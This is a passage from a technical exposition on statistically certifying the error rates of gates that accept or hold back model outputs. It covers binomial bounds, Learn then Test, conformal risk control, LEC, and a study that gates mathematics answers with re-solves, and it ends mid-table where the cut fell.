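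The error in the bounds matters because bounds that are too low let the search move on to looser thresholds, so the reported coverage is higher than a correct search would have reached. With 3,911 accepted images, a bound below 1% allows at most 17 errors, and the chosen gate made 31. The gate may still meet its target. On the other half of the images, it made about 36 errors in 3,928 accepted images, or 0.92%. The search did not use that half, so the ordinary binomial bound applies. The bound on the error rate is 1.21% at 95% confidence and about 1.5% at 99.9%, with 78% coverage.

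### The gap in the proof

Geifman and El-Yaniv's proof sketch wrongly treats the threshold at each step as fixed in advance when it applies the binomial bound, and then adds up thirteen allowed failure probabilities of δ/13. The second threshold depends on whether the first one passed, which depends on labels that the second test reuses. The search can therefore move toward thresholds that happen to look good on those labels.

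The search visits 13 thresholds but could have ended up at any of about 5,000, so a correction that covers every threshold it might have visited would have to divide δ by 5,000. The required sample grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests. At a 1% target and δ = 0.1%, a gate that makes no errors needs 943 accepted images if the correction counts 13 thresholds, and 1,535 if it counts 5,000.

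The original correction is enough under two extra conditions: the candidate thresholds don't depend on the calibration set, and the true accepted error rate never rises when the threshold rises. Call a threshold bad if its true error rate is above the target, and good otherwise. Under the second condition, every good threshold is above every bad one. If a good threshold fails its test by chance, the search moves up and tests only good thresholds from then on. So the first bad threshold to pass must be on the path the search would take if it knew the true error rates. That path has 13 thresholds and doesn't depend on the labels, so the 13 allowances add up to δ. The operator can therefore rely on the target, but not on a returned bound that is lower than the target.

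An operator can meet the first condition by taking the candidate thresholds from the scores of separate, unlabeled cases. The second condition is harder to check. The CIFAR-10 results look consistent with it, since the error rate falls with each stricter target, but a score that is highest for a group of wrong answers would violate it. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies the 2017 method to software that identifies molecules from mass spectra. It states the binomial bound for a fixed threshold, then runs the same search with δ/k.

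### Learn then Test

*Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021), by Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, dealt with the related problem of choosing how long a prediction set should be. A prediction set is a list of possible answers, such as three diagnoses for one image. Lengthening the lists can't increase the risk, such as the chance of leaving out the right answer. The calibration can therefore start with very long lists and shorten them until the upper bound on the risk reaches the target, without correcting for the number of lengths it tries.

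The accepted error rate of a gate doesn't behave so well. If a gate accepts 100 outputs with two errors, and a stricter threshold removes 20 correct ones, the error rate rises from 2% to 2.5%. *Learn then Test*, by the same group with Emmanuel Candès, was written for such cases. It treats the choice of a threshold as a series of statistical tests:

1. Fix a list of candidate thresholds without looking at the calibration labels.
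2. For each threshold, take as the null hypothesis that the gate's accepted error rate is above α.
3. Compute a p-value from the exact binomial formula. This is the probability that a gate with an error rate of exactly α would make as few errors as observed, or fewer, in the same number of accepted cases. It is at most δ exactly when the binomial bound is at most α.
4. Reject null hypotheses by a procedure that keeps the chance of even one false rejection below δ.

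Each rejected hypothesis certifies one threshold. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the certified thresholds meet the target, so the operator can choose among them by any criterion, including coverage on the same data.

The simplest procedure for step 4 is the Bonferroni correction, which compares each p-value with δ/N, where N is the number of thresholds. Fixed-sequence testing orders the thresholds before the test, usually from strictest to loosest, and compares each p-value with the full δ. It stops at the first threshold that fails and certifies only those before it.

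Fixed-sequence testing doesn't need to divide δ among the thresholds because only one test can cause the first mistake. The procedure can certify a threshold whose true error rate is above α only if it certifies the first such threshold in the order, and the chance of that is at most δ. The argument works for every order and every shape of the error curve, so a poor order reduces coverage but doesn't invalidate the certificate.

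Suppose the company with the customer replies labels 2,500 drafts and tests five thresholds for a 1% target with δ = 5%:

| Threshold | Accepted drafts | Errors | p-value | Bonferroni (limit 1%) | Fixed sequence (limit 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 500 | 0 | 0.7% | certified | certified |
| 0.95 | 700 | 2 | 2.9% | fails | certified |
| 0.90 | 900 | 3 | 2.1% | fails | certified |
| 0.80 | 1,200 | 8 | 15.4% | fails | fails, stop |
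| 0.70 | 1,800 | 10 | 3.0% | fails | not tested |

Bonferroni certifies only the strictest gate, with 20% coverage. Fixed-sequence testing certifies three gates, so the company can use the threshold of 0.90, with 36% coverage. The gate at 0.70, in the last row, has a p-value of 3.0%, below the 5% limit, and would accept twice as many drafts. The company can't use it because the test at 0.80 failed, and skipping that threshold after seeing the result would again mean choosing one that may have passed by luck. The company could have planned for this by starting sequences at two points of the list, each with an allowance of 2.5%, but the second sequence would not have helped because 3.0% is above that allowance.

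*Learn then Test* applied the method to ImageNet with a residual network, a target error rate of 15% and δ = 10%. Each of 100 random splits used 5,000 images for calibration and the other 45,000 to check the result. The grid had 1,001 evenly spaced thresholds from 0 to 1, and the procedure left out those that accepted fewer than 25 calibration images. The paper shows the error rates and the share of held-back images only as plots. A valid method may exceed the 15% target in about ten of the 100 splits on average. Because the splits reuse the same 50,000 images, the results are weak evidence of how the gate would perform on images from another source.

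On such a grid, Bonferroni compares each p-value with about 0.01%. A gate that accepts 3,000 calibration images then passes if its observed error rate is at most 12.6%, compared with 14.1% under fixed-sequence testing. The difference is larger at a 1% target, where a gate with no observed errors needs 917 accepted cases under Bonferroni and 230 under fixed-sequence testing.

Neighboring thresholds accept almost the same images, so their p-values are strongly correlated, and Bonferroni, which allows for the worst case, is more conservative than necessary. A more general procedure in *Learn then Test* splits δ among the thresholds at the start. Whenever a threshold passes, the procedure redistributes its share to others by rules fixed in advance. Fixed-sequence testing is the special case in which the first threshold starts with all of δ.

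Bounds that hold for the whole grid at once still have an advantage, because the operator can compare them with any number of targets afterwards. *ShiftGuard* (2026) uses them for image classifiers. Its grid contains every combination of scoring method, threshold and calibration size (250, 500 or 1,000 images), and all the bounds hold simultaneously with 95% probability. For each of its two targets, the study selects the gate that accepts the most calibration images among those whose bound meets the target. The second target requires no further correction. A fixed sequence certifies only one target, so a company that ran it for 1% and again for 2% would have to split δ between the two runs for both certificates to hold simultaneously.

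### Fast decision models in 2026

Messoudi and Mansar used fixed-sequence testing for the small, fast models introduced in the previous section. Nobody reviews the cases that the gate holds back. A message that doesn't pass is blocked, and a document that the gate can't safely discard is passed to the language model. The accepted error rate is the share of unsafe messages among those let through, or of relevant documents among those discarded.

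Messoudi and Mansar took up to 200 candidate thresholds from the scores of separate data and tested them from strictest to loosest. The strictest thresholds accept only a few cases, and a gate that accepts 20 cases can't pass a test for a 5% target even if all 20 are correct. Testing stops at the first failure, so starting with such a threshold would leave none certified. They therefore skipped every threshold that accepted fewer than 45 calibration cases, the minimum for α = 5% and δ = 10%. For looser targets, they kept the minimum of 25 from *Learn then Test*. Skipping thresholds this way doesn't invalidate the guarantee because it depends only on the scores and not on the labels.

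The results cover 47 pairs of a model and a dataset, each with six target error rates from 5% to 50%. The test certified a gate in 153 of the 282 settings. At the 5% target, it did so for only 10 of the 47 pairs, and none of these gates exceeded 5% error on the test data. The shortcut of choosing a threshold by its observed error rate gave a usable gate for 23 pairs, but 19 of these gates exceeded the target. Even at the 50% target, the test certified no gate for 11 pairs.

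Certification can make a gate less strict. A commercial model called Jev gives each message a score that its maker presents as a probability. For a 15% error target on a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts, an operator who trusted the scores would accept messages that score below 0.15. On test data, this gate accepted 68.7% of the harmless messages, with an error rate of 3.3% among accepted messages. The certified gate accepted 96.8% of the harmless messages, with an error rate of 12.8%. The scores overstated the risk in that range, so a gate set using labeled data could accept more messages and still meet the target.

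Better scores also make more gates certifiable. Messoudi and Mansar trained a small open model on about 10,000 examples, which took 37 minutes on one graphics card. With the same number of calibration cases, the test certified a gate in 13 of 36 settings before the training and in 31 afterwards.

### Certifying coverage as well

If a guarantee bounds only errors, a gate can meet it by accepting nothing. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (Li, 2026) reports an example from software that assigns network alerts to types of attack. In one training run, a classifier met its limit on the accept-and-wrong rate because it never handled an alert on its own. The result did not recur when Li retrained the classifier, but the bound does not rule it out.

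A gate that accepts nothing can't be certified on its accepted error rate, because it has no accepted cases to test. But an operator with 100,000 labeled cases could certify a gate that accepts only 299 of them and makes no errors on those, which is a coverage of about 0.3%.

Li's remedy is to require a minimum coverage ρ in addition to the limit α on the accept-and-wrong rate. Together, the two conditions limit the accepted error rate to α/ρ (see the first section). They also imply that the system correctly handles at least ρ − α of all alerts, which is 45% when α = 5% and ρ = 50%. The limit on errors holds on average over calibration sets, while the lower bound on coverage holds with high probability for the gate in use.

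Li also points out that a gate can lower its error rate by counting vaguer answers as correct. In the 2017 ImageNet results, for example, with the same network and the same 2% error target, the gate accepted 59% of new images when the correct label could be any of the network's top five guesses, but only 26% when the first guess had to be right.

*Learn then Test* already contains a way to certify a gate's accepted error rate and its coverage together. The operator computes a p-value for each requirement and uses the larger. If the gate misses either requirement, the larger p-value is at least as large as the one for that requirement, so the chance of wrongly passing the gate is still at most δ. In the company's example, the threshold of 0.90 accepts 900 of 2,500 drafts. The p-value for coverage of at least 34% is about 1.8%, so the company can claim this coverage together with the 1% error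 rate at δ = 5%. It can't claim 35%, for which the p-value is about 15%.

The paper tested this idea on CIFAR-10, with a gate that holds back pictures that appear to come from outside the dataset and lists possible classes for the rest. The gate could hold back at most 5% of genuine CIFAR-10 pictures (a coverage of at least 95%) and omit the true class from the list for at most 1% of the accepted ones. Over 1,000 random splits with δ = 10%, the procedure that passes on allowances broke a limit 10% of the time, the full failure rate allowed.

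Yu and Liu add a third quantity, the value of the accepted outputs minus a penalty for the cases held back, and bound all three at once for every pair of thresholds on a grid. Their method also works for graded losses. For each labeled case, they compute A·(L − α), which is the loss minus the target if the gate accepts the case and zero if the gate holds it back. The average is at or below zero exactly when the average loss on accepted cases meets the target, so the method never divides by an estimate of coverage.

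The uncertainty in this average still grows when the operator converts it into a margin on the accepted loss, because the conversion divides by coverage. A Hoeffding-type bound has the same width however few cases the gate accepts, so its margin at 4% coverage is 25 times as wide as at full coverage. Yu and Liu instead use the observed variance, which is small when the gate holds back most cases because most of the averaged values are then zero. Their margin therefore grows by a factor of only about five, the square root of 25. The binomial test on accepted cases already behaves this way for right-or-wrong labels.

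In the experiments, the method's gain depended on the task. On COCO, a set of photographs in which the model labels every pixel, the method certified gates with up to 22 percentage points more coverage than the Hoeffding baseline. On ImageNet, its bounds on the accepted error rate were about ten times tighter than those of a valid comparison method, except at the highest coverage, where the two tied. On ADE20K, another pixel-labeling dataset, each image was scored only as right or wrong, and the Hoeffding baseline did better.

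## Mathematics answers served at a 1.5% error target, 2026

Competition mathematics suits a test of strict error targets because each problem has one final answer that software can check against the known solution, which makes answers easy to label. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) used such problems to test PriceCheck, a method that aims to hold language-model answers to error targets between 0.5% and 2%. Its gates accept an answer when automatic checks, such as solving the problem again, agree with it.

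### The answers and the checks

Five models, all fine-tuned from the same open 8-billion-parameter model, each attempted the 500 problems in the public MATH-500 set. Lee and colleagues excluded 169 of the 2,500 attempts that had no readable final answer, mostly because the model reached its length limit, and five more that lacked complete check data. Of the remaining 2,326 answers, 99 were wrong, a base error of 4.26%. Counting the unreadable attempts as failures would raise the base error to 10.7%.

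None of the checks uses the correct answer. In a re-solve, a model solves the problem again from the beginning, and the check agrees if the final answer is the same. In a backward probe, one model writes reasoning that leads from the problem to the proposed answer, and a second model derives an answer from that reasoning. The check agrees if the two answers match. A re-solve by the 8-billion-parameter model agreed with 80.2% of the correct answers and 9.0% of the wrong ones, and generated about 5,400 tokens (word fragments). A backward probe agreed with 70.1% of the correct answers and 10.8% of the wrong ones, and generated about 1,000 tokens.

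From these rates, Lee and colleagues predict how a gate will behave. Let π be the share of answers that are correct, and let a₁ and a₀ be the probabilities that the gate accepts a correct and a wrong answer. Then

coverage = π·a₁ + (1 − π)·a₀, and accepted error rate = (1 − π)·a₀ / coverage.

A gate that accepts an answer whenever one re-solve agrees has a predicted coverage of 0.957 × 0.802 + 0.043 × 0.090 = 77% and a predicted error rate of 0.5%. The actual gate accepted 76.4% of the answers, and 0.68% of those were wrong.

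Requiring several re-solves to agree makes the gate stricter, but less so than if the re-solves were independent. Three independent re-solves would all agree with 52% of the correct answers and 0.07% of the wrong ones. In the pool, three re-solves all agreed with 75% of the correct answers and 3% of the wrong ones, because the re-solving model gets easy problems right nearly every time and repeats the same mistake on some of the hard ones. PriceCheck's predictions account for this variation between problems, but they are less reliable for error rates than for coverage, so Lee and colleagues use the predictions to design gates and labeled cases to certify the gates.

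The final list has 23 rules. Some accept an answer if two or three of three backward probes agree, and others if the first one, two, three or four re-solves all agree. A "race" keeps re-solving until it has, for example, two agreements and accepts, or three disagreements and rejects. The remaining rules start with the check that takes less compute and send only the undecided answers to the one that takes more.

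### Results at targets from 0.5% to 2%

Lee and colleagues split the pool in 15 ways. Ten splits divide the problems at random into a calibration half and a test half. Each of the other five holds out all of one model's answers for testing, so the calibration and test sides contain the same problems. These five measure how well a gate works for a new model on familiar problems, which is an easier test than new problems.

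The method applies the exact binomial test to all 23 rules with δ = 5% and a Bonferroni correction, and picks the certified rule with the highest coverage. A rule without errors therefore needs ln(23/0.05) / −ln(1 − α) accepted answers to pass. In the table, a split on which no rule passes counts as zero coverage. The judge is a language model asked whether the answer is correct, and the process reward model is trained to grade each step of a solution. Both use 24 thresholds.

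| Target | Error-free answers needed | PriceCheck: splits certified, mean coverage | Judge | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1,224 | 5 of 15, 23.2% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75% | 815 | 12 of 15, 57.0% | 5 of 15, 20.1% | 1 of 15, 3.9% |
| 1% | 611 | 15 of 15, 72.1% | 15 of 15, 61.1% | 8 of 15, 32.1% |
| 1.5% | 406 | 15 of 15, 76.1% | 15 of 15, 71.9% | 15 of 15, 66.6% |
| 2% | 304 | 15 of 15, 78.9% | 15 of 15, 80.8% | 15 of 15, 74.2% |

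The split sizes explain the upper rows. The calibration halves hold 1,150 to 1,169 answers, too few to certify a 0.5% target even if a gate accepted every answer and made no errors. The five splits by model leave 1,857 to 1,865 answers for calibration. On these splits, one rule passed at 0.5%, the unanimous vote of four re-solves. It accepted about 70% of the answers and no wrong ones in the whole pool. At 0.75%, certification requires at least 815 accepted answers, which is about 70% of a half, so this rule is borderline. PriceCheck certified a gate on seven of the ten halves at that target.

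At a 1.5% target, a rule that accepts 830 answers can make up to three errors and still pass. On seven of the halves, only the unanimous votes of three and of four re-solves passed. Across the whole pool, the vote of three accepted 1,665 answers, three of them wrong, and held back 96 wrong answers and 565 correct ones.

Much of PriceCheck's advantage comes simply from re-solving problems. Lee and colleagues also tried a plain success score, the share of four re-solves that agree with the answer. It certified on as many splits as PriceCheck at error targets of 0.5%, 1% and 1.5%, with 73.6% coverage at 1.5%. It used about 21,500 tokens per answer, compared with 15,000 for PriceCheck.

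Gates based on the models' own confidence failed certification on every split at every target. Lee and colleagues tried two such scores: the probability of "Yes" when they asked the model whether the answer was correct, and the average log-probability of the words in its solution. Their AUROCs were 0.56 and 0.71, against 0.5 for a random score. But to cut a base error of 4.26% to 1.5%, a gate must accept a wrong answer at most about a third as often as a correct one. That ratio is about one ninth for a re-solve. At the thresholds that best separated right from wrong answers, it was one half for the log-probability and three quarters for the "Yes" score, which by the formula above would give error rates of 2.1% and 3.2%.

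Lee and colleagues also had each competing score accept as many answers as PriceCheck did on each split, 10,504 in total over the 15 splits. PriceCheck accepted 44 wrong answers (0.4%), the judge 60, the process reward model 97, the log-probability 295 and the "Yes" score 372 (3.5%). The process reward model's error rate in this comparison was 0.9%, but it certified a 1% target on only 8 of the 15 splits because a certificate must also allow for sampling error.

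### Answers to the same problem fail together

The counts so far treat the 2,326 answers as independent, but the answers cover only 492 problems. The usual measure of dependence between answers to the same problem is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between problems. It is 0 if knowing that one answer is wrong doesn't help predict whether other answers to the same problem are wrong, and 1 if all answers to a problem are right or wrong together. Lee and colleagues measured 0.45. At this correlation, if one model's answer to a problem is wrong, another model's answer to it has about a 47% chance of being wrong, compared with 4% for an answer picked at random.

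The three wrong answers that passed the unanimous vote of three show this dependence. For the seven halves that selected this rule, the published error rates imply that the test half contained all three wrong answers four times and none of them three times. If the answers belonged to three different problems, the chance that all three would fall in the same half every time would be about 1 in 16,000, so they are almost certainly three models' answers to one problem. The study uses the same set of re-solutions to check every answer to a problem, and the model that re-solves is one of the five that wrote the answers. If that model makes the same mistake three times, every stored answer with this mistake passes.

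Survey statisticians express the loss of information as an effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would give an equally precise estimate. For n cases in groups of m with intraclass correlation ρ, it is

n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ).

With 4.74 answers per problem, the denominator is 2.68. The pool of 2,326 answers is therefore equivalent to about 870 independent ones, and the 830 answers that a gate accepts in a half are equivalent to about 310. Even a weak correlation matters if the groups are large. Kaur calculates that at ρ = 0.1, test prompts in groups of 25 have an effective sample size of only 29% of their number.

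The formula describes only the variance of an average, which is not enough for an exact bound. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, warns that putting an effective sample size into a formula for independent samples does not automatically give a valid guarantee, and Kaur calls it a first-order heuristic. Noonan also shows that the same data can have several effective sample sizes. About 1,000 sentences drawn as whole documents were equivalent to 217 independent ones for estimating the middle of a score's distribution, and to 621 for its 95th percentile. An operator therefore has to measure the correlation among the accepted cases, because the 0.45 describes all answers in the pool.

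Under the unanimous vote, all accepted answers to a problem match the same re-solves, so they are the same answer and are either all right or all wrong. Each problem therefore counts as a single observation, as does a group with perfectly correlated scores in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024).

Each half of the data has about 250 distinct problems. If the operator tested only one gate, and it accepted an answer to every problem in a half with no errors, the upper bound on its error rate would be 1 − 0.05^(1/250) = 1.19%. A half therefore can't support a 1% claim, which takes at least 299 error-free cases. With the correction for 23 rules, the bound would be 2.4%. The unanimous vote of three accepted answers to only 341 of the 492 problems, or about 170 per half, so the bounds would be 1.7% and 3.5%. At that acceptance rate, certifying 1% with 23 rules would take about 880 problems in a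 half, even if the gate made no errors.

Lee and colleagues report the difference. For their problem-based bound, they divide the number of accepted answers and the number of errors by the average number of accepted answers per accepted problem. For the unanimous vote, this gives 341 cases with 0.6 errors. The bounds below use the whole pool and a single test at 95% confidence, with no correction for testing 23 rules.

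| Gate | Accepted answers | Wrong | Accepted problems | Bound counting answers | Bound counting problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous vote of three | 1,665 | 3 | 341 | 0.47% | 1.20% |
| Race to two agreements | 1,857 | 10 | 390 | 0.91% | 1.64% |
| Process reward model | 1,724 | 16 | 418 | 1.41% | 2.14% |
| Model's "Yes" probability | 1,724 | 62 | 373 | 4.42% | 5.62% |

The order of the gates is the same in both columns, which supports the comparison between methods. The evidence for the certificates is weaker. No bound in the last column is below 1%, and only the first is below 1.5%. Lee and colleagues kept one answer per problem for calibration and redrew these answers 20 times for each of the 15 splits. The corrected test certified no gate at 1.5% in any of the 300 cases. Fixed-sequence testing, which doesn't divide δ, certified a gate in at most 23 of the 300.

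If the problems are independent, the simplest valid method is to keep one random answer per problem and apply the ordinary binomial test. Noonan gives another that uses every row by applying Hoeffding's inequality to group totals, and it allows any dependence within groups. For 492 problems with the same number of answers each, it adds 5.5 percentage points to the observed error rate, so it is useless at a 1% target. The problem-based bound lies between these methods and the naive one. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, it passed a bad gate at most 3.6% of the time at a nominal 5%, but they have no general proof that it is valid.

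Approximate corrections for grouped data can work well enough at higher error rates. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated a text classifier with 90% accuracy and about three texts per person. Resampling intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true accuracy about 92% of the time instead of the intended 95%. Intervals based on an effective sample size, with a further correction for the number of people, came close to 95%. These simulations don't cover error rates near 1%, where a sample may contain one failed problem or none.

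### The cost of designing rules on the same data

The Bonferroni correction accounts for choosing among 23 rules if the operator wrote the list before seeing the calibration labels. Lee and colleagues drew up their list using the same pool that they later split for testing. To measure how much this reuse helped, they repeated the whole process 20 times with the problems divided into thirds. They selected up to 20 rules from 87 candidates on one third, certified on the second, and measured the result on the last.

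| Target | Repeats that certified a gate | Mean coverage when certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 of 20 | – |
| 1% | 5 of 20 | 79.3% |
| 1.5% | 10 of 20 | 76.3% |
| 2% | 13 of 20 | 78.2% |

At 1.5%, certification thus succeeds in half of the repeats, down from all 15 splits. With the process reward model and rules chosen in the same way from 508 candidates, it succeeded in 8 of 20 repeats. The rate dropped because the rules no longer benefit from the test data and because the calibration third holds only about 694 answers, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. At 0.5%, even ten rules, the fewest in any repeat, require 1,058 accepted answers without an error, which is more than the calibration third holds.

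The design step may also have selected the wrong rules. The unanimous vote of four would have accepted about 480 of the 694 answers without an error, enough to certify an error rate of at most 1.5% when 20 rules are tested. But the design step selected for high coverage, so it presumably left this rule out in many of the repeats that certified nothing.

The gates that passed at 1.5% had an error rate of 0.63% on the last third. Across all targets, 9 of 56 selected gates had an observed error rate above the target. The excess was statistically significant for two of them, about as many as chance would produce.

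Lee and colleagues chose the target in a similar way. They made 1.5% their main target because it was the strictest level at which half of these repeats certified a gate. Yu and Liu require an operator to fix the target, the score and the list of thresholds without using the certification data. If a company loosens its target until a gate is certified, the Bonferroni correction does not account for that extra choice.

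Lee and colleagues also tried selecting gates at the 0.5% target without the correction. They used the binomial test with the full δ for every rule, and separately a shortcut that passes any rule whose observed error rate meets the target. Both methods produced a gate on every split, but the selected gates exceeded 0.5% error on test data. With the correction, only 5 of 15 splits yielded a certificate, and none of those gates exceeded the target.

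One of the ten halves shows how this can happen. The race to two agreements accepted ten wrong answers in the whole pool, and the published figures imply that all ten fell in the test half, where its error rate was 1.06%. On the calibration half, it had accepted about 911 answers without an error. At a 0.5% target, that is enough for an uncorrected test, which requires 598, but not for the corrected test, which requires 1,224. At a 1% target, the corrected test requires only 611, so the race would still have passed. If the ten errors were independent, all of them would land in the test half about once in 1,000 splits. Errors that come in groups would all land there much more often, and the Bonferroni correction doesn't account for that.

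*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) used the same 500 problems to measure how testing many candidate rules makes certification harder. Its rules accept an answer if Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs, confirms a formal version of it and the proof meets further conditions. With 125 candidate rules, 151 calibration problems and an error target of 15%, Bonferroni certified no rule on any of 20 random partitions. Choosing one rule on separate data and testing only that one led to certification on 12 of the 20. The selected rules accepted about 21% of the problems, or about 32 of 151. Even if no accepted answer is wrong, certification requires at least 49 accepted problems when testing 125 rules, but only 19 when testing one. Better software for translating the problems into Lean raised the accepted share to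 about 48%, and Bonferroni then succeeded on 17 of 20 partitions.

### Where the 1.5% certificate applies

Lee and colleagues state that the binomial certificate requires independent calibration cases and rules fixed independently of those cases. They call their own tests on several answers per problem "nominal". The 15 successes at 1.5% are therefore evidence that the gates did well on this pool, where the held-out error rate stayed below the target every time, but they don't count as valid certificates. They also aren't separate confirmations, because all the splits reuse the same 99 wrong answers.

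Even with one answer per problem, a certificate would apply only to the overall error rate across the five models' readable answers to problems like these. One model or one type of problem could have a higher rate. The 76.1% coverage is also a share of readable answers, equal to about 71% of all attempts.

On Minerva, a second set of 272 mathematics problems, the models answered 62.5% correctly, and a re-solve agreed with 43.5% of the wrong answers, compared with 9.0% on MATH-500. A gate that accepted an answer whenever one re-solve agreed would have an error rate of about 24% on Minerva.

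## Question answering with guarantees that hold on average, 2025 and 2026

The certificates for mathematics answers needed hundreds of accepted answers without an error, partly because they had to hold with 95% probability for the gate in use. Several methods for question answering with language models give a weaker guarantee, that the error rate stays below the target on average over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. This lets them accept more answers with the same number of labels. They usually build on conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues published in 2024.

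### Conformal risk control

Suppose the operator has n calibration cases, and each has a loss between 0 and 1 at every possible threshold. Conformal risk control picks the loosest threshold at which

(sum of the n losses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 stands for the next case, the one that the gate will meet in use. Its loss is unknown, so the rule assumes the worst. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, breaks down the proof that this works. In outline:

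1. Put the calibration cases and the next case together, and let t* be the loosest threshold at which the average loss of all n + 1 cases is at most α. The operator can't compute t* without the next case's label, but the proof only needs it to exist.
2. At the operator's own threshold t, the average over all n + 1 cases is at most α whatever the next case turns out to be. Since t* is the loosest threshold with this property, t is at least as strict.
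3. If a case's loss never rises when the gate tightens, the next case's loss at t is no greater than its loss at t*.
4. The threshold t* depends on all n + 1 cases in the same way. If the cases are exchangeable, the next case's expected loss at t* equals the expected average over all of them, which is at most α.

The accept-and-wrong rate satisfies step 3. A case has a loss of 1 if the gate accepts a wrong output and 0 otherwise, so making the gate stricter never increases the loss.

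The accepted error rate is a ratio, so the operator first has to rewrite it as an average over cases, using the loss A·(L − α) from the section on image classifiers. This loss can rise as the gate gets stricter, because an accepted correct answer has a loss of −α, which becomes 0 when the gate holds the answer back. Angelopoulos notes that the rule can miss its target arbitrarily badly for such losses.

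### 99 cases against 299

With no accepted errors in the calibration set, the rule requires 1/(n + 1) ≤ 1%, or n ≥ 99. One accepted error raises the minimum to 199, and each further one adds 100. These totals include the cases that the gate holds back, because the target, the accept-and-wrong rate, is a share of all cases.

At n = 99, the rule sets the threshold just above the highest-scoring wrong output in the calibration set. The gate's accept-and-wrong rate exceeds 1% if the calibration set contains none of the highest-scoring wrong outputs that together make up 1% of all traffic, which happens with probability 0.99⁹⁹, or 37%. The mean rate over calibration sets is at most 1%, but the rate exceeds 2% for 13.5% of calibration sets and 3% for 4.9% of them.

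With 299 cases and the same rule of accepting everything above the highest-scoring wrong output, the chance that the accept-and-wrong rate exceeds 1% falls to 0.99²⁹⁹, just under 5%. This rate can therefore also have a high-probability guarantee, but that requires a stricter gate, whose rate averages at most 1/300, or 0.33%.

Adding labels reduces how far the gate's true error rate exceeds the target, but not how often, so the guarantee still holds on average rather than with high probability. With 9,999 labeled cases, the rule allows 99 accepted errors, and the true error rate is above 1% for about 49% of calibration sets but above 1.2% for only about 3%.

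An average guarantee can be reasonable for a company that recalibrates many gates and cares about its total wrong replies over a year. A company that calibrates one gate and keeps it for years draws only one calibration set, and with 99 cases it has a 37% chance of a bad draw.

The 99 cases also do not support the claim that at most 1% of sent replies are wrong. If the gate accepts 40% of drafts, that claim requires that at most 0.4% of all drafts be both accepted and wrong, and the rule needs at least 249 cases for that limit. The company would also need to know the acceptance rate in advance, but that rate depends on the threshold that the calibration picks.

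### Weighted votes over several solutions

*Pause and Reflect* (Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps before it answers. The model solves each problem several times, and each solution gets a weight from a quality score, such as the output of a model trained to grade reasoning. The method picks the answer with the largest combined weight and uses that answer's share of the total weight as the success score. For example, if three solutions with a weight of 0.2 each give 12 and two with a weight of 0.9 each give 15, the method picks 15, with a score of 1.8/2.4 = 75%.

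The gate returns the winning answer if its score passes a threshold set by conformal risk control. The guarantee applies to the accept-and-wrong rate, which Gu and colleagues call the confident-error rate. They tested four open models on four benchmarks with three kinds of quality score, and report that the observed rates were consistent with the targets, given the variation between calibration splits and test sets.

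On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 90.1% of the returned answers were correct, and the gate held back less than 5% of problems. A plain majority vote with no gate was right on 82% of problems. Abstention alone can't explain this gain, because reducing the majority vote's error from 18% to 9.9% would require holding back at least 9% of problems, by the formula for minimum abstention. The weighted vote must therefore have been right on more than 85.6% of problems before the gate held any back.

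The guarantee does not cover the 90.1%. Gu and colleagues prove that a gate raises the accuracy of the answers it returns if and only if it accepts a larger share of the correct answers than of the wrong ones. A gate whose score lacks this property can still meet its target by accepting fewer answers.

### From COIN to LEC

COIN (Zhiyuan Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) chooses its threshold using an upper confidence bound on the error rate among accepted answers, so its guarantee holds with high probability.

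Wang is also the first author of LEC, short for linear expectation constraints, which appeared as a preprint in December 2025 and at a machine learning conference, ICML, in 2026. Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2026), in *LEC*, argue that confidence bounds like COIN's are often too conservative, and replace them with an average guarantee. They require

E[A·(L − α)] ≤ 0,

which is the accepted-error target in the linear form given above.

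To enforce this with calibration data, the method sorts the cases by success score, highest first, and keeps a running total, adding 1 − α for each wrong answer and subtracting α for each correct one. It then picks the loosest threshold at which the total is −1 or less, which means that (errors + 1) / accepted cases is at most α. At a 1% target, 100 accepted cases with no errors are enough, as are 200 with one error.

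The average here is a ratio of expectations, the expected number of accepted errors divided by the expected number of accepted answers. It gives more weight to gates that accept more. Suppose half of all calibration sets lead to a gate with 80% coverage and a 1% error rate, and the other half to one with 5% coverage and a 15% error rate. The pooled rate is 1.8%, although the mean of the two error rates is 8%. (It also differs from the false discovery rate, a target for finite batches that the next section covers.)

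Wang, Aniri and colleagues tested LEC on 8,000 questions from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, using half of them for calibration in each of 500 random splits. With a 5% target error rate and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, LEC accepted 71.9% of the correct answers. A gate based on the exact binomial bound accepted 62.4%, and Hoeffding's inequality gave no usable threshold. The error rate among the answers LEC accepted, averaged over splits, was just below the target.

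These tests counted an answer as correct if software scored its similarity to the reference answer at 0.6 or higher. Under this rule, a gate on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model could accept every correct answer at a 15% error target. A later study required answers to match an accepted form after cleanup of punctuation and articles, and the same model got 54.7% of TriviaQA questions wrong. The two studies also used different prompts and selected questions differently, but a certified error rate of 5% still means little without the grading rule.

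### Seven cases on which the argument fails

The proof for LEC adds the next case's loss, which is at most 1, to the calibration total, which is at most −1, and concludes that the next case's expected loss is at most 0. This step treats the next case as interchangeable with the calibration cases at the chosen threshold, but the operator chose that threshold because the calibration losses were low there, without using the next case.

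Seven cases are enough to show the problem. Sort them by score, best first, and suppose that all are correct except the sixth. Draw six at random for calibration and use the one left over as the next case. This satisfies exchangeability, the only condition in LEC's theorem. With a 20% target, a correct answer subtracts 0.2 and a wrong one adds 0.8, and the total has to reach −1:

| Next case | Running total over the other six | Gate accepts | Next case |
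|---|---|---|---|
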